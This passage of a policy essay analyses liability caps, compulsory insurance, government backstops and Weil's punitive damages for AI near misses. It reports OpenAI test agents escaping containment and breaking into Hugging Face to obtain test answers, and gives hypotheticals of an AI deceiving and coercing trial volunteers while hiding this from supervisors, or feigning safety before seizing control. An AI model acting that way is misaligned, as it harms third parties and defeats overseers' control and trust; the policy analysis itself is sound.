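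Trout thought a liability cap would not encourage carelessness if it was well above what developers could pay. Trout suggested that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would make developers scale back their activity without making them more careful. But scaling back may be the right response when an activity is very dangerous, as Shavell's model of the nuclear plant showed. The largest developers are also worth much more now, so a $200 billion cap could protect assets that victims might otherwise claim.

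Compulsory insurance would also address a selection problem. The developers that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and they would find a premium due this year harder to ignore than damages they might owe someday.

No insurer would cover anything close to $200 billion, so a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), proposed that the government indemnify developers for risks private insurers cannot cover. Developers would have to take part and pay a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend partly on experts' estimates of the risk, unlike the 1957 nuclear fee, which depended only on a reactor's power.

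The government would collect these estimates through a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question, such as how likely a model of a given size is to cause a given disaster, and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30 percent of experts choose "more than 1 in 1,000" when the group expected only 10 percent to do so, those who chose it earn a bonus. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they believe most of the others will. Developers have a reason to lie because lower estimates reduce their fees. The government could therefore ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

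Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, using a formula that favors projects with many contributors. A project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would get $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

The survey encourages experts to answer honestly, but they may not know the odds. Many of the experts consulted for WASH-740 refused even to guess. Trout also acknowledges that no government could compensate anyone for human extinction, so the fee for that risk would be a tax on danger rather than insurance.

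The December 2025 study proposed a more practical first step, which would require only the few frontier developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance each. Their policies could not exclude biological weapons or infrastructure failure, and developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout concluded from conversations with insurers that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit per year, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. A reactor site's $500 million policy costs about 0.2 percent of its limit per year, so AI cover would cost roughly 27 to 45 times as much per dollar. At 10 percent, premiums would cover a payout of the full limit every ten years. Insurers may not expect losses that often, but they charge extra when they cannot estimate the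 risk.

To fill the gap, the state would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, it would threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly, which would cost developers more. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* also recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses. Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* uses shipowners' mutual insurance clubs, which date from 1855, as a model for covering AI agents.

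### The layered proposals of 2026

Trout later joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. Trout has disclosed this and says that the research for the 2025 study was finished before the move and that AIUC did not fund it. AIUC's July 2026 report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, has 37 authors, including people from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though not every author endorses every claim.

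Trout and colleagues are fairly optimistic about insurance for ordinary AI failures, and think large businesses could have billions of dollars of cover by 2030. They expect private insurers to provide limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. For the largest risks, they suggest combining a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, special liability rules, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop.

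Investors who buy a catastrophe bond put up money in advance and receive interest, but lose some or all of the money if the disaster happens. This removes any doubt about whether they will pay. The bonds are expensive, because $20 billion of cover would require investors to put up the full $20 billion. They provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover.

Under the AIUC plan, as CSIS describes it, private insurance would provide about $500 million of cover, an industry pool would then provide an amount in the low tens of billions, and the federal government would cover losses above both. Trout and colleagues call the proportions of their plan illustrative, so these amounts show only its rough scale.

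Both papers describe the Price-Anderson Act as having a layer of government coverage on top. For large reactors, this overstates the government's commitment, because Congress has promised only to consider a plan for paying victims above the cap. An AI law with a guaranteed federal layer would therefore give victims more than the nuclear law does.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but not create it yet. First, the government would build a database of AI incidents. State regulators would identify which losses are uninsurable and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Licensed organizations would check how companies use AI, so that insurers could tell careful customers from careless ones. None of these recommendations would require developers to buy insurance.

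The delay is partly meant to give Congress time to define what the backstop covers. A reactor accident happens at a known site, but a defect in an AI model might cause thousands of separate losses across the country, and somebody would have to decide whether they count as one event. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. CSIS wants the law to specify the kind of failure, the minimum loss and the official who certifies the event.

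More data would help insurers price common AI failures, but it would help much less with catastrophes. After decades of nuclear premiums, economists' estimates of the liability cap's value still differed by a factor of thousands. If Congress waits until it can measure the worst risks, it may never act, and the public will bear those risks in the meantime.

### What a $20 billion pool would pay

The nuclear pool spreads a disaster's cost over 95 reactors. A $20 billion pool would cost their owners about $210 million per reactor, roughly a quarter more than the current maximum. If five frontier AI developers shared a pool of that size equally, each would owe $4 billion.

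| Damage | Private insurance | Industry pool | Each developer's share of the pool | Left to taxpayers or victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | $900 million | $0 |
| $20 billion | $500 million | $19.5 billion | $3.9 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $20 billion | $4 billion | $79.5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $500 million | $20 billion | $4 billion | $9.98 trillion |

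The loss in the last row is comparable to that from COVID-19, whose direct health losses Trout and colleagues put at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. Many experts worry that AI could help somebody start a pandemic, and the pool would cover 0.2 percent of a loss that size.

A pool with only five members is fragile. If one developer defaulted, the AI pool would lose 20 percent of its money, whereas a default on one reactor's share would deprive the nuclear pool of about 1 percent. The developer that caused the disaster might well be the one that could not pay. A disaster could also make investors and customers abandon the whole industry just as the payments fell due. Reactor owners would still have electricity to sell, unless the regulator closed their plants. A mutual insurer that collected premiums in advance would reduce the danger of default.

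However, a small pool gives its members much stronger reasons to be careful. A developer would pay 20 cents of each dollar the pool paid for its own accident, compared with about one cent for the owner of a single reactor. It would also have a financial stake in its rivals' safety. If each developer had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an accident that used up the pool, that risk would impose an expected loss of $4 million a year on every other developer. The four rivals' combined stake would be $16 million, enough to pay for a serious inspection team. Under the original nuclear pool, the comparable stake in each reactor was $4,000.

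### Would insurers make developers safer?

Supporters want compulsory insurance to prevent disasters as well as pay for them. Insurers could charge careless developers more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, doubt that this would work. According to CSIS's summary of their 2025 study, cyber insurers competed on price instead of demanding better security, asked shallow questions, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff also think insurers would struggle to judge how dangerous a particular AI developer is.

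Trout answers that catastrophe cover would be different because one mutual or joint insurer would probably have a monopoly. Customers could not leave for a cheaper, less demanding rival, and no competitor could copy the insurer's safety research. The insurer could demand specific precautions even if it could not price them, as cyber insurers have done with stronger login checks. It could also base premiums on how widely a developer deploys its models, which would at least discourage reckless expansion.

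Giving one insurer a monopoly is a good answer to the problem of competition, but it does not give the insurer the knowledge it needs. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on compulsory reactor liability cover, employs engineers to inspect the plants, and they have time to learn a reactor design because it lasts for decades. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. A developers' mutual could borrow staff from those companies, but the developers would then both own the insurer and supply its experts.

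A monopoly insurer's incentive to prevent accidents also depends on the liability rule. If developers are liable only for negligence, courts will tend to compare them with the rest of the industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can then save money by keeping standards low, so that fewer developers count as careless. Under strict liability, the insurer pays whether or not the developer was careless, so it saves money by preventing accidents. This is a strong reason to adopt strict liability and compulsory insurance together.

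The 2025 study also changed Trout's view of why developers might take too much risk. It found that the largest companies could pay a $20 billion judgment, so being judgment-proof was not their main problem. The study put more weight on the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy, and overconfident founders. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if OpenAI or xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash. If so, a premium of a few hundred million dollars may not change their behavior much either, and the insurer's power to inspect and refuse coverage would matter more.

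Trout and colleagues point to the nuclear industry, where they credit peer inspections and the mutual property insurer with improving safety. But the Peach Bottom case suggests that peer pressure worked best when a regulator could close a plant. Property insurance would also give AI developers less reason to police each other than it gives nuclear operators, because an AI disaster might kill thousands of people without damaging a data center. The nuclear example therefore supports using insurance alongside a strong regulator, but gives little support for using it instead of one.

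### Is AI really uninsurable?

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted." According to CSIS, they noted that existing policies were already paying some AI claims and predicted that specialist cover would develop as it did for cyberattacks. Insurers have continued to sell new AI policies without government help. AI losses are also becoming familiar. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

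They may well be right about ordinary losses. An insurer can learn from thousands of chatbot errors and use them to price future ones. But the cyber insurance market took about twenty years to mature, and most cyber policies still exclude some kinds of catastrophe or set low limits. If AI insurance follows the same path, businesses will be able to insure against a faulty customer service agent but not against a $100 billion disaster.

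CSIS replies that if the optimists are right, a backstop would never pay out and so cost nothing. But as Heyes argued about the nuclear liability cap, a guarantee has value even if nobody ever uses it. The backstop would benefit developers and their investors immediately and could change how much risk they take.

It is also doubtful that developers need the guarantee. CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. That may be true of a hospital or a bank whose partners demand proof of insurance. But OpenAI built frontier models with a reported $300 million of cover, whereas General Electric threatened in 1957 to stop work on its reactor without such a guarantee. Congress could reasonably want to protect victims or help ordinary businesses adopt AI, but it has little evidence that frontier development would stop without a backstop.

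### What a backstop does to the incentive to be careful

Suppose a developer worth $900 billion causes $100 billion of damage. Under strict liability without a cap, it would owe the full amount. If its liability ended at the top of the pool, it would pay $4 billion plus its insurance premiums. By Shavell's formula, it would then stop spending on precautions when another dollar would still prevent $25 of expected harm. A small developer with $5 billion in assets would be almost that careless even without a backstop, because it could not pay the rest of the damages. The backstop would therefore weaken the incentives of the richest developers most.

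Evidence from terrorism insurance suggests that a government backstop can make the people it protects less careful. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew cover, which grounded some airlines and stalled construction projects. Congress responded in 2002 by agreeing to share insurers' losses from future attacks. Trout and colleagues, who cite this evidence, call the program a straight subsidy. They prefer the nuclear arrangement, in which the industry pays before the government does. CSIS also favors this arrangement in its recommendation, but elsewhere it calls for a backstop modeled on the terrorism law.

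Trout and colleagues argue that the government already carries the risk, since no one would believe a promise never to help disaster victims or rescue a vital industry. An explicit agreement, they say, would at least let the government demand fees, safety measures and information in advance. They add that Price-Anderson has earned the government money, but that is only because no accident has ever reached the federal layer, and the fees would not have covered one that did.

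A stronger argument for an advance agreement is that the government can bargain while developers still want something from it. But the government could help victims without releasing the developer from liability, by paying them quickly and then recovering the money from the developer, over many years if necessary. Japan did something like this after Fukushima, when it advanced money to TEPCO without ending the company's liability. The approach might work better for AI, because the largest developers are worth far more than TEPCO was. CSIS leaves open whether a developer would still owe the excess once the federal layer began to pay.

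### Who would accept the risk

If a law required developers to insure against all the harm their models could do, insurers could block a model by refusing to cover it. They currently sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of cover, so nobody could legally train a frontier model that might cause a $100 billion disaster. Insurers would have no public mandate for that decision, and they would not weigh AI's benefits as a legislature should. An insurer loses money if a model causes an epidemic but gains nothing if the model helps cure a disease. It might also reasonably refuse a risk that the public would take, only because it had too little capital.

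If the law requires insurance only up to a limit, the insurer's approval means much less. As with reactor insurance, a company that sells a $2 billion policy has no reason to ask whether the damage could reach $200 billion. By setting the limit, the legislature allows development to proceed despite the other $198 billion in possible damage and decides whether taxpayers or victims will bear it.

If insurers refused to cover frontier AI, Trout's fallback is for the state to make them do so or push developers to insure each other. Trout writes that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory." That view is defensible, but it means the legislature accepts the risk before any insurer examines it. Insurers can then influence the price and demand precautions, but they cannot refuse the risk on the public's behalf.

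A firm backstop would at least require lawmakers to state the risk they were accepting for the public. In a system like the one CSIS describes, they would have to vote for a law under which a $100 billion disaster could cost taxpayers about $80 billion. Under the staged plan, they could postpone that vote for years while developers released more capable models, and no one would have promised to compensate people harmed by a disaster in the meantime.

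## Proposals for strict liability and punitive damages for AI near misses

Every insurance plan for AI has a limit, and a developer has little financial reason to prevent harm above it. Gabriel Weil, the Touro University law professor who criticized the Illinois shield, wants to charge developers for that harm before it happens. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, its developer would pay for the accident and for the risk it had taken.

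Weil illustrates the problem in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A company has a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion from a new system and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world with it. This is a good bet for the company. But U.S. regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. At one-in-a-million odds, the expected loss is $80 billion, which is more than the company's expected gain of $50 billion.

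### Strict liability, insurance and punitive damages

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 law paper by Weil, makes a three-part proposal.

Developers would be strictly liable for the harm their most dangerous systems cause. Courts already apply this rule to uncommon activities that remain dangerous however carefully people do them. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody knows how to make these systems reliably safe. Courts in negligence cases also rarely consider whether the defendant should have done the activity at all. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was texting, but not whether the trip was necessary.

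Developers would also have to carry more insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities grow. Weil suggests that a regulator could estimate the worst harm a system might do and set the required coverage, instead of granting or refusing a license. The developer could go ahead if it found an affordable policy or raised enough capital to insure itself. As in other insurance plans, the requirement is meant to restrain developers whose leaders underestimate the danger.

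The third part is punitive damages for near misses. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the hundred victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

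Weil rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make reactors safe, so nuclear liability can focus on compensating victims, whereas no known set of rules would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. This fairly describes nuclear power today, but Congress adopted the liability cap in 1957 under much the same uncertainty that Weil considers a reason against a cap.

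### How the formula works

Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives this formula for the punitive damages a plaintiff would receive:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

- *S* is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- *N* is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system.
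- *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *CT* is all the compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct.
- *EP* is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, and *EA* is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

Elasticity here measures how much precautions against the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.

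Suppose *N* is $1 billion, and a system is expected to cause $5 million of harm through billing errors and $5 million by deceiving its supervisors. Preventing billing errors does little to prevent a catastrophe, so suppose that harm has an elasticity of 0.2 and the harm from deception has an elasticity of 1. The average elasticity is 0.6. The victims of the billing errors would share about $167 million in punitive damages, and the victims of the deception about $833 million.

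The elasticities only divide *N* among the plaintiffs. If preventing small harms did almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, every elasticity would be tiny, but the ratios could stay the same and the developer would still owe all of *N*. A developer that makes a catastrophe less likely is therefore rewarded only if the jury notices and chooses a lower *N*.

The post is also unclear about *CT*. It defines the term as expected harm, but later suggests that a jury need only estimate the harm the system has actually done. Its reason is that the developer would presumably withdraw a system after such a failure. The two readings give very different awards if the near miss was unlikely.

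### An illustration with extinction

Suppose the system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, for which *N* is $80 billion, also has a 10 percent chance of causing a near miss that does $10 million of damage. The expected compensable harm is then $1 million. The victims' actual losses are ten times that, so under the formula they receive ten times *N*, or $800 billion. The award has to be this large because the developer has a 90 percent chance of paying nothing.

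If the jury used the actual harm for *CT*, the award would be only $80 billion. The developer would then pay $8 billion on average, a tenth of the risk it imposed on everyone else. The clinical trial example has the same flaw, because a $2 billion award covers the whole risk only if the near miss was certain.

The law on fatal accidents could produce a much lower figure. In almost every state, wrongful death damages compensate survivors for what they lost but exclude the value of the life to the person who died. Weil points out that, by that logic, a quick extinction with no survivors would produce no damages. He doubts that courts would go that far, but he wants legislatures to include the value of the lost life in damages.

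No developer could buy insurance for an $800 billion award today. Weil told AXRP that policies top out at around $10 billion, although his paper assumed that insurers might cover up to $1 trillion. An insurer that sold an $800 billion policy would have to charge at least $80 billion, which equals the expected harm. The developer would then pay that amount before deploying the system, as Weil intends. But California and New York do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so their legislatures would have to change that rule too.

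Without insurance, the result depends on what the developer owns. The table assumes a developer worth $1 trillion and keeps the chance of extinction at one in a million.

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Most the developer can pay | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| 10% | $800 billion | $800 billion | $80 billion |
| 1% | $8 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
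| 0.1% | $80 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

In theory, the award rises as near misses become rarer, which keeps the developer's expected payment at $80 billion. But the award soon exceeds what the developer owns, and the developer is again judgment-proof. A developer worth $10 billion would expect to pay only $1 billion even with a 10 percent chance of a near miss.

### Catastrophes without warning

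Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that the plan would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to give warning. An AI system might behave well until it could do enormous damage, and a company that expected this would not expect to pay any damages before the catastrophe.

In the interview, Weil gives several reasons the plan might work. It can work with few near misses, as long as there is a good chance that a dangerous system will cause one before it causes a catastrophe. If a legislature announced the rule in advance, the plan might not need any, since companies would take precautions to avoid the awards. He also thinks that some dangerous systems would reveal themselves. One might aim only to finish its current task, so the prospect of being caught afterwards would not deter it, and another might try to seize control too early and fail. These cases are plausible, but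 they are guesses about how future systems will behave.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small, visible failures without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in the post but argues that the formula would not reward it, because punitive damages depend on the catastrophic risk and would stay the same unless the developer eliminated compensable harm entirely. The table shows that this is true only while the developer can pay. Reducing the chance of a near miss from 10 percent to 1 percent would save the developer $70 billion in expected damages and leave the chance of extinction unchanged.

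Compulsory insurance would help with both problems, because an insurer would charge for the risk before anything went wrong. But insurers would expect to pay only after a near miss or a smaller disaster, so a policy would cost very little if they thought an AI system would either work perfectly or kill everyone.

Weil also notes that a foreign developer may own too little in the United States to pay an American judgment. Liability has little effect on governments, which can often refuse to be sued and do not respond to costs as companies do. And it does not reward a developer for safety research that its competitors can copy, so Weil would subsidize that research separately.

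### Could a jury estimate the risk?

Weil would have experts test the system for particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that a capable system would take it. If there were a 10 percent chance that a system could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a 2 percent chance that a system with that capability would cause it, the expected harm would be $2 billion. Adding up the expected harm from each route would give a minimum for *N*, since the experts might have missed some routes.

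The jury would have to judge the risk as it looked when the developer made its decision. The near miss might show what the developer should have known, but the jury could not treat it as proof that a catastrophe had been likely.

A jury would hear experts who disagreed enormously about the chance of extinction. If one put it at 1 in a billion and another at 1 in 10,000, *N* would be $80 million by the first estimate and $8 trillion by the second. Weil thinks juries can make large errors without distorting the incentive, as long as they are not biased in one direction. This also requires that the developer can pay the largest awards, because otherwise the errors do not cancel out. Suppose the right award is $800 billion, and a jury is equally likely to choose $80 billion or $1.52 trillion. The average award is correct, but a developer worth $1 trillion would pay only $540 billion on average.

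Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and highly variable. Developers facing such unpredictable penalties might decide that good lawyers are a more reliable investment than safety research. Trout would rather charge developers a fee before each training run.

Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, thinks a fee suits carbon better than AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. By the time of a trial, the system will have failed in a particular way, and the jury will know more than anyone could have known before deployment. He adds that any safety policy depends on an estimate of the risk, and that regulators have to make theirs earlier than juries do and with less information.

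This is a good reply to Trout, whose fee requires much the same estimate, but it works less well against ordinary regulation. A regulator can order a developer to isolate its dangerous tests without deciding whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in a billion, because the precaution may be worth its cost either way.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting the jury's discretion with a fixed formula, in which punitive damages rise with the number of warning signs on a checklist. Weil finds that formula arbitrary, partly because many of the signs are matters of degree, but he would welcome a legislature enacting a better one if someone could devise it.

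### Constitutional limits on punitive awards

American courts normally allow punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil would drop that requirement, so a developer could owe punitive damages after ordinary carelessness or under strict liability. He considers this a much bigger request than strict liability itself and doubts that courts would agree to it without a statute.

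The Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer, leaving him with a verdict far above his policy limit. Utah's courts awarded $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award, writing that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" between punitive and compensatory damages would satisfy due process. It added that the limit might be as low as one to one when the compensation is already substantial. The ratio is 200 to 1 in the clinical trial example and 80,000 to 1 in the extinction illustration.

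The Court also rejected an argument that resembles Weil's. Utah's highest court had defended the award partly because State Farm hid its conduct so well that it would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. The Supreme Court replied that the rarity of punishment had little to do with the harm the plaintiffs had suffered. Steven Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky had similarly argued for increasing damages to make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes, and Weil builds on their work.

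An earlier case, *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), is more favorable. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damage, a ratio of 526 to 1, against a company that had knowingly made a worthless claim to oil and gas rights. As Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct* recounts, the opinion gave the example of a man who fires a gun wildly into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could award punitive damages of far more than $10. The example is very close to a near miss, but the gunman was reckless, and a developer under Weil's rule might not be.

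The most serious obstacle to punitive damages for AI near misses is probably *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), in which a smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. The jury may consider harm that the conduct could have caused, but only to the plaintiff. It may treat danger to the public as evidence that the conduct was especially bad, but it may not punish the company directly for that danger.

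If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm to each person is $10. For a hundred plaintiffs, that comes to $1,000. For the world's roughly eight billion people, it comes to about $80 billion, nearly all of which is expected harm to people outside the lawsuit.

Weil replies that a statute could warn developers in advance, since the Court is concerned about defendants who lack fair notice of a penalty. A statute would help, but the rule against using punitive damages to punish harm to people outside the lawsuit would still apply. A legislature might do better to make the payment a civil penalty owed to the state, which represents everyone exposed. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but a court could at least consider the danger to the whole public. The plan would then be closer to Trout's fee, except that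 developers would pay after an accident instead of before training.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to a California complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and had apparently broken in to get the answers to the test.

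The break-in at Hugging Face is close to what Weil means by a near miss. The agents did something OpenAI had not intended, and the damage was small enough for the company to pay for. Better isolation and monitoring would have made both this break-in and a much worse one less likely, so the elasticity is probably high. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

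OpenAI could answer that agents looking for test answers were never likely to cause a catastrophe. Weil accepts that a developer might owe little if it could show it had good reason to be confident of this, but he doubts that most developers could.

The size of the award would be very hard to predict because almost all of it would depend on the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. If a jury found that the test had carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, *N* would be $100 million. If it also found a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, *N* would be just over $80 billion.

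The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, current systems already produce many warnings. But Weil's plan requires an injured plaintiff, and many of these incidents may have hurt nobody outside the company. The prospect of an $80 billion award would also give a developer a strong reason to keep quiet about them. The plan would work better alongside a law that requires developers to report such incidents, as Illinois's new law does for the most serious ones.

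California's suit against OpenAI does not seek damages of this kind. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on November 16, alleging that OpenAI had misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct was a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards. Boone (2026) reports both sides in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

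The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation of the state's unfair competition law. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total up to $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted every user OpenAI had misled as a separate violation, but reaching $80 billion would take at least 16 million violations by each defendant.

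The nuisance claim deals most directly with future danger. If California persuades a judge that OpenAI's conduct interferes with the public's rights, the judge can order the company to stop. California does not have to put a dollar value on a catastrophe to win this claim.

### Where lawmaking stands

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill is almost the reverse of the Illinois shield. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Developers could not argue that the model had acted on its own.

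Under the bill, victims could collect the full amount from any developer that had contributed to the model, and the developers would divide the cost among themselves. A company that released a model for others to download and modify would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would cancel contracts that make customers pay a developer's liability. Businesses that only used the model would owe nothing, but victims could still sue them under other laws, so the bill does not fully channel liability the way nuclear law does.

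The bill doesn't require insurance or provide for punitive damages, so victims could still collect only what the developers were able to pay. It also leaves near misses to existing law. The Hugging Face break-in would fall under the bill's strict liability only if a court decided that it had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Strict liability would therefore begin at about the point where many developers could no longer pay, which is the problem Weil's punitive damages are supposed to solve.

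Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when a defective system harms them. Weil is skeptical of product liability as a remedy for catastrophic risk. To show that a product's design is defective, a victim usually has to identify a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the injury, and nobody may know of one for a frontier model. Product liability also normally requires a sale, so it might not cover agents that escape from a company's internal test.

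Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help people hurt in ordinary accidents by making lawsuits easier, but it would not by itself make a developer pay for a catastrophe that had not happened.

Like the Trump administration, Weil wants to rely more on liability than on regulation, but he thinks existing liability law is too weak for that. After a near miss, a victim would often have to prove carelessness to win compensation, and malice or recklessness to win punitive damages. A developer that had followed the industry's usual precautions might owe nothing, even if those precautions left a serious risk of catastrophe.

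Weil's plan would be difficult to enact. In the AXRP interview, he said that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that many state legislators fear a fight with technology companies. He expects the plan to have a better chance if the public demands strong action on AI, because making companies pay for the risks they take is less drastic than banning their models.

### Does charging for a risk permit it?

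Strict liability usually applies to activities that the law allows. A construction company may use dynamite, but it must pay if the rubble hits somebody. Weil would treat frontier AI in much the same way. If a developer thought its system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, Weil would want it to wait six months for better safety tools, but punitive damages would leave that decision to the developer.

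If extinction is priced at $80 quadrillion, a developer that expects $1 trillion in profit would find it worth accepting an extinction risk of up to 1 in 80,000. Many people would refuse that risk if asked. Most of the punitive damages might also go to the victims of the small accident rather than to everyone else put at risk. Weil suggests that some of the damages could go elsewhere, but no payment could compensate people after an extinction.

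The plan would also change what punitive damages mean. Courts now use them to condemn outrageous conduct. Weil would use them mainly to make a company pay the full cost of what it does, so a developer could owe billions without having done anything a court would call wrong. The damages would then work like a price for risky activity, and companies generally feel entitled to do what they have paid for.

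Legally, though, making developers pay for a risk does not have to mean permitting them to impose it. Weil wants any AI safety law to state that it does not replace tort claims. A developer would then have to follow the safety rules and still pay for the risk that remained. A legislature could also ban a system even if its developer was willing to pay.

Compulsory insurance is closer to a permit, because a developer that could not self-insure would need a large enough policy before deploying its system.

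If a state adopted punitive damages without the insurance requirement or any safety rules, only the threat of a lawsuit would discourage developers from taking the risk. A rich developer could still go ahead if it expected to earn enough, and so could a poor one, because it would never have to pay most of the award.

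## Whether a liability law can accept a risk on the public's behalf

In *Duke Power*, the Supreme Court held that Congress could cap nuclear liability, but it did not decide whether a vote in Congress can morally replace the consent of people who live near the plants.

### The argument that it can

If a power plant, dam or airport needed permission from everyone it might harm, a single person could stop it, and everybody would lose the benefits. People who disagree about which risks are worth taking need a way to decide together, and a vote by elected representatives is probably the fairest they have. Few people think a speed limit is illegitimate just because some pedestrian never agreed to it.

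Supporters of the Price-Anderson Act can also point out that Congress extended it in 1965, 1975, 1988, 2005 and 2024. Between the original Act and the latest extension, voters had 33 congressional elections in which they could have chosen members who would repeal it. Even if the nearly empty House of 1957 did not think hard about a catastrophe, Congress knew about Chernobyl and Fukushima when it kept the cap in 2024.

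Renewal is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks, though. Existing reactors keep their protection if the Act lapses, so a vote against renewal would not have restored any claims to people living near them. Voters also rarely consider the liability cap when choosing a representative. Congress does not have to vote on the cap again until 2065, when a child born near a reactor in 2030 will be 35.

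### The argument that it cannot

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued in *Nuclear Power and Public Policy* (1980) that the liability limit denies victims due process. In her view, people have a right to seek full compensation from whoever seriously injures them, and Congress took away part of that right to help an industry. The Supreme Court had already rejected a similar constitutional argument, but a constitutional law can still be unjust. The usual reply is that a bankrupt utility could not have paid in full anyway, but the cap also protects richer companies.

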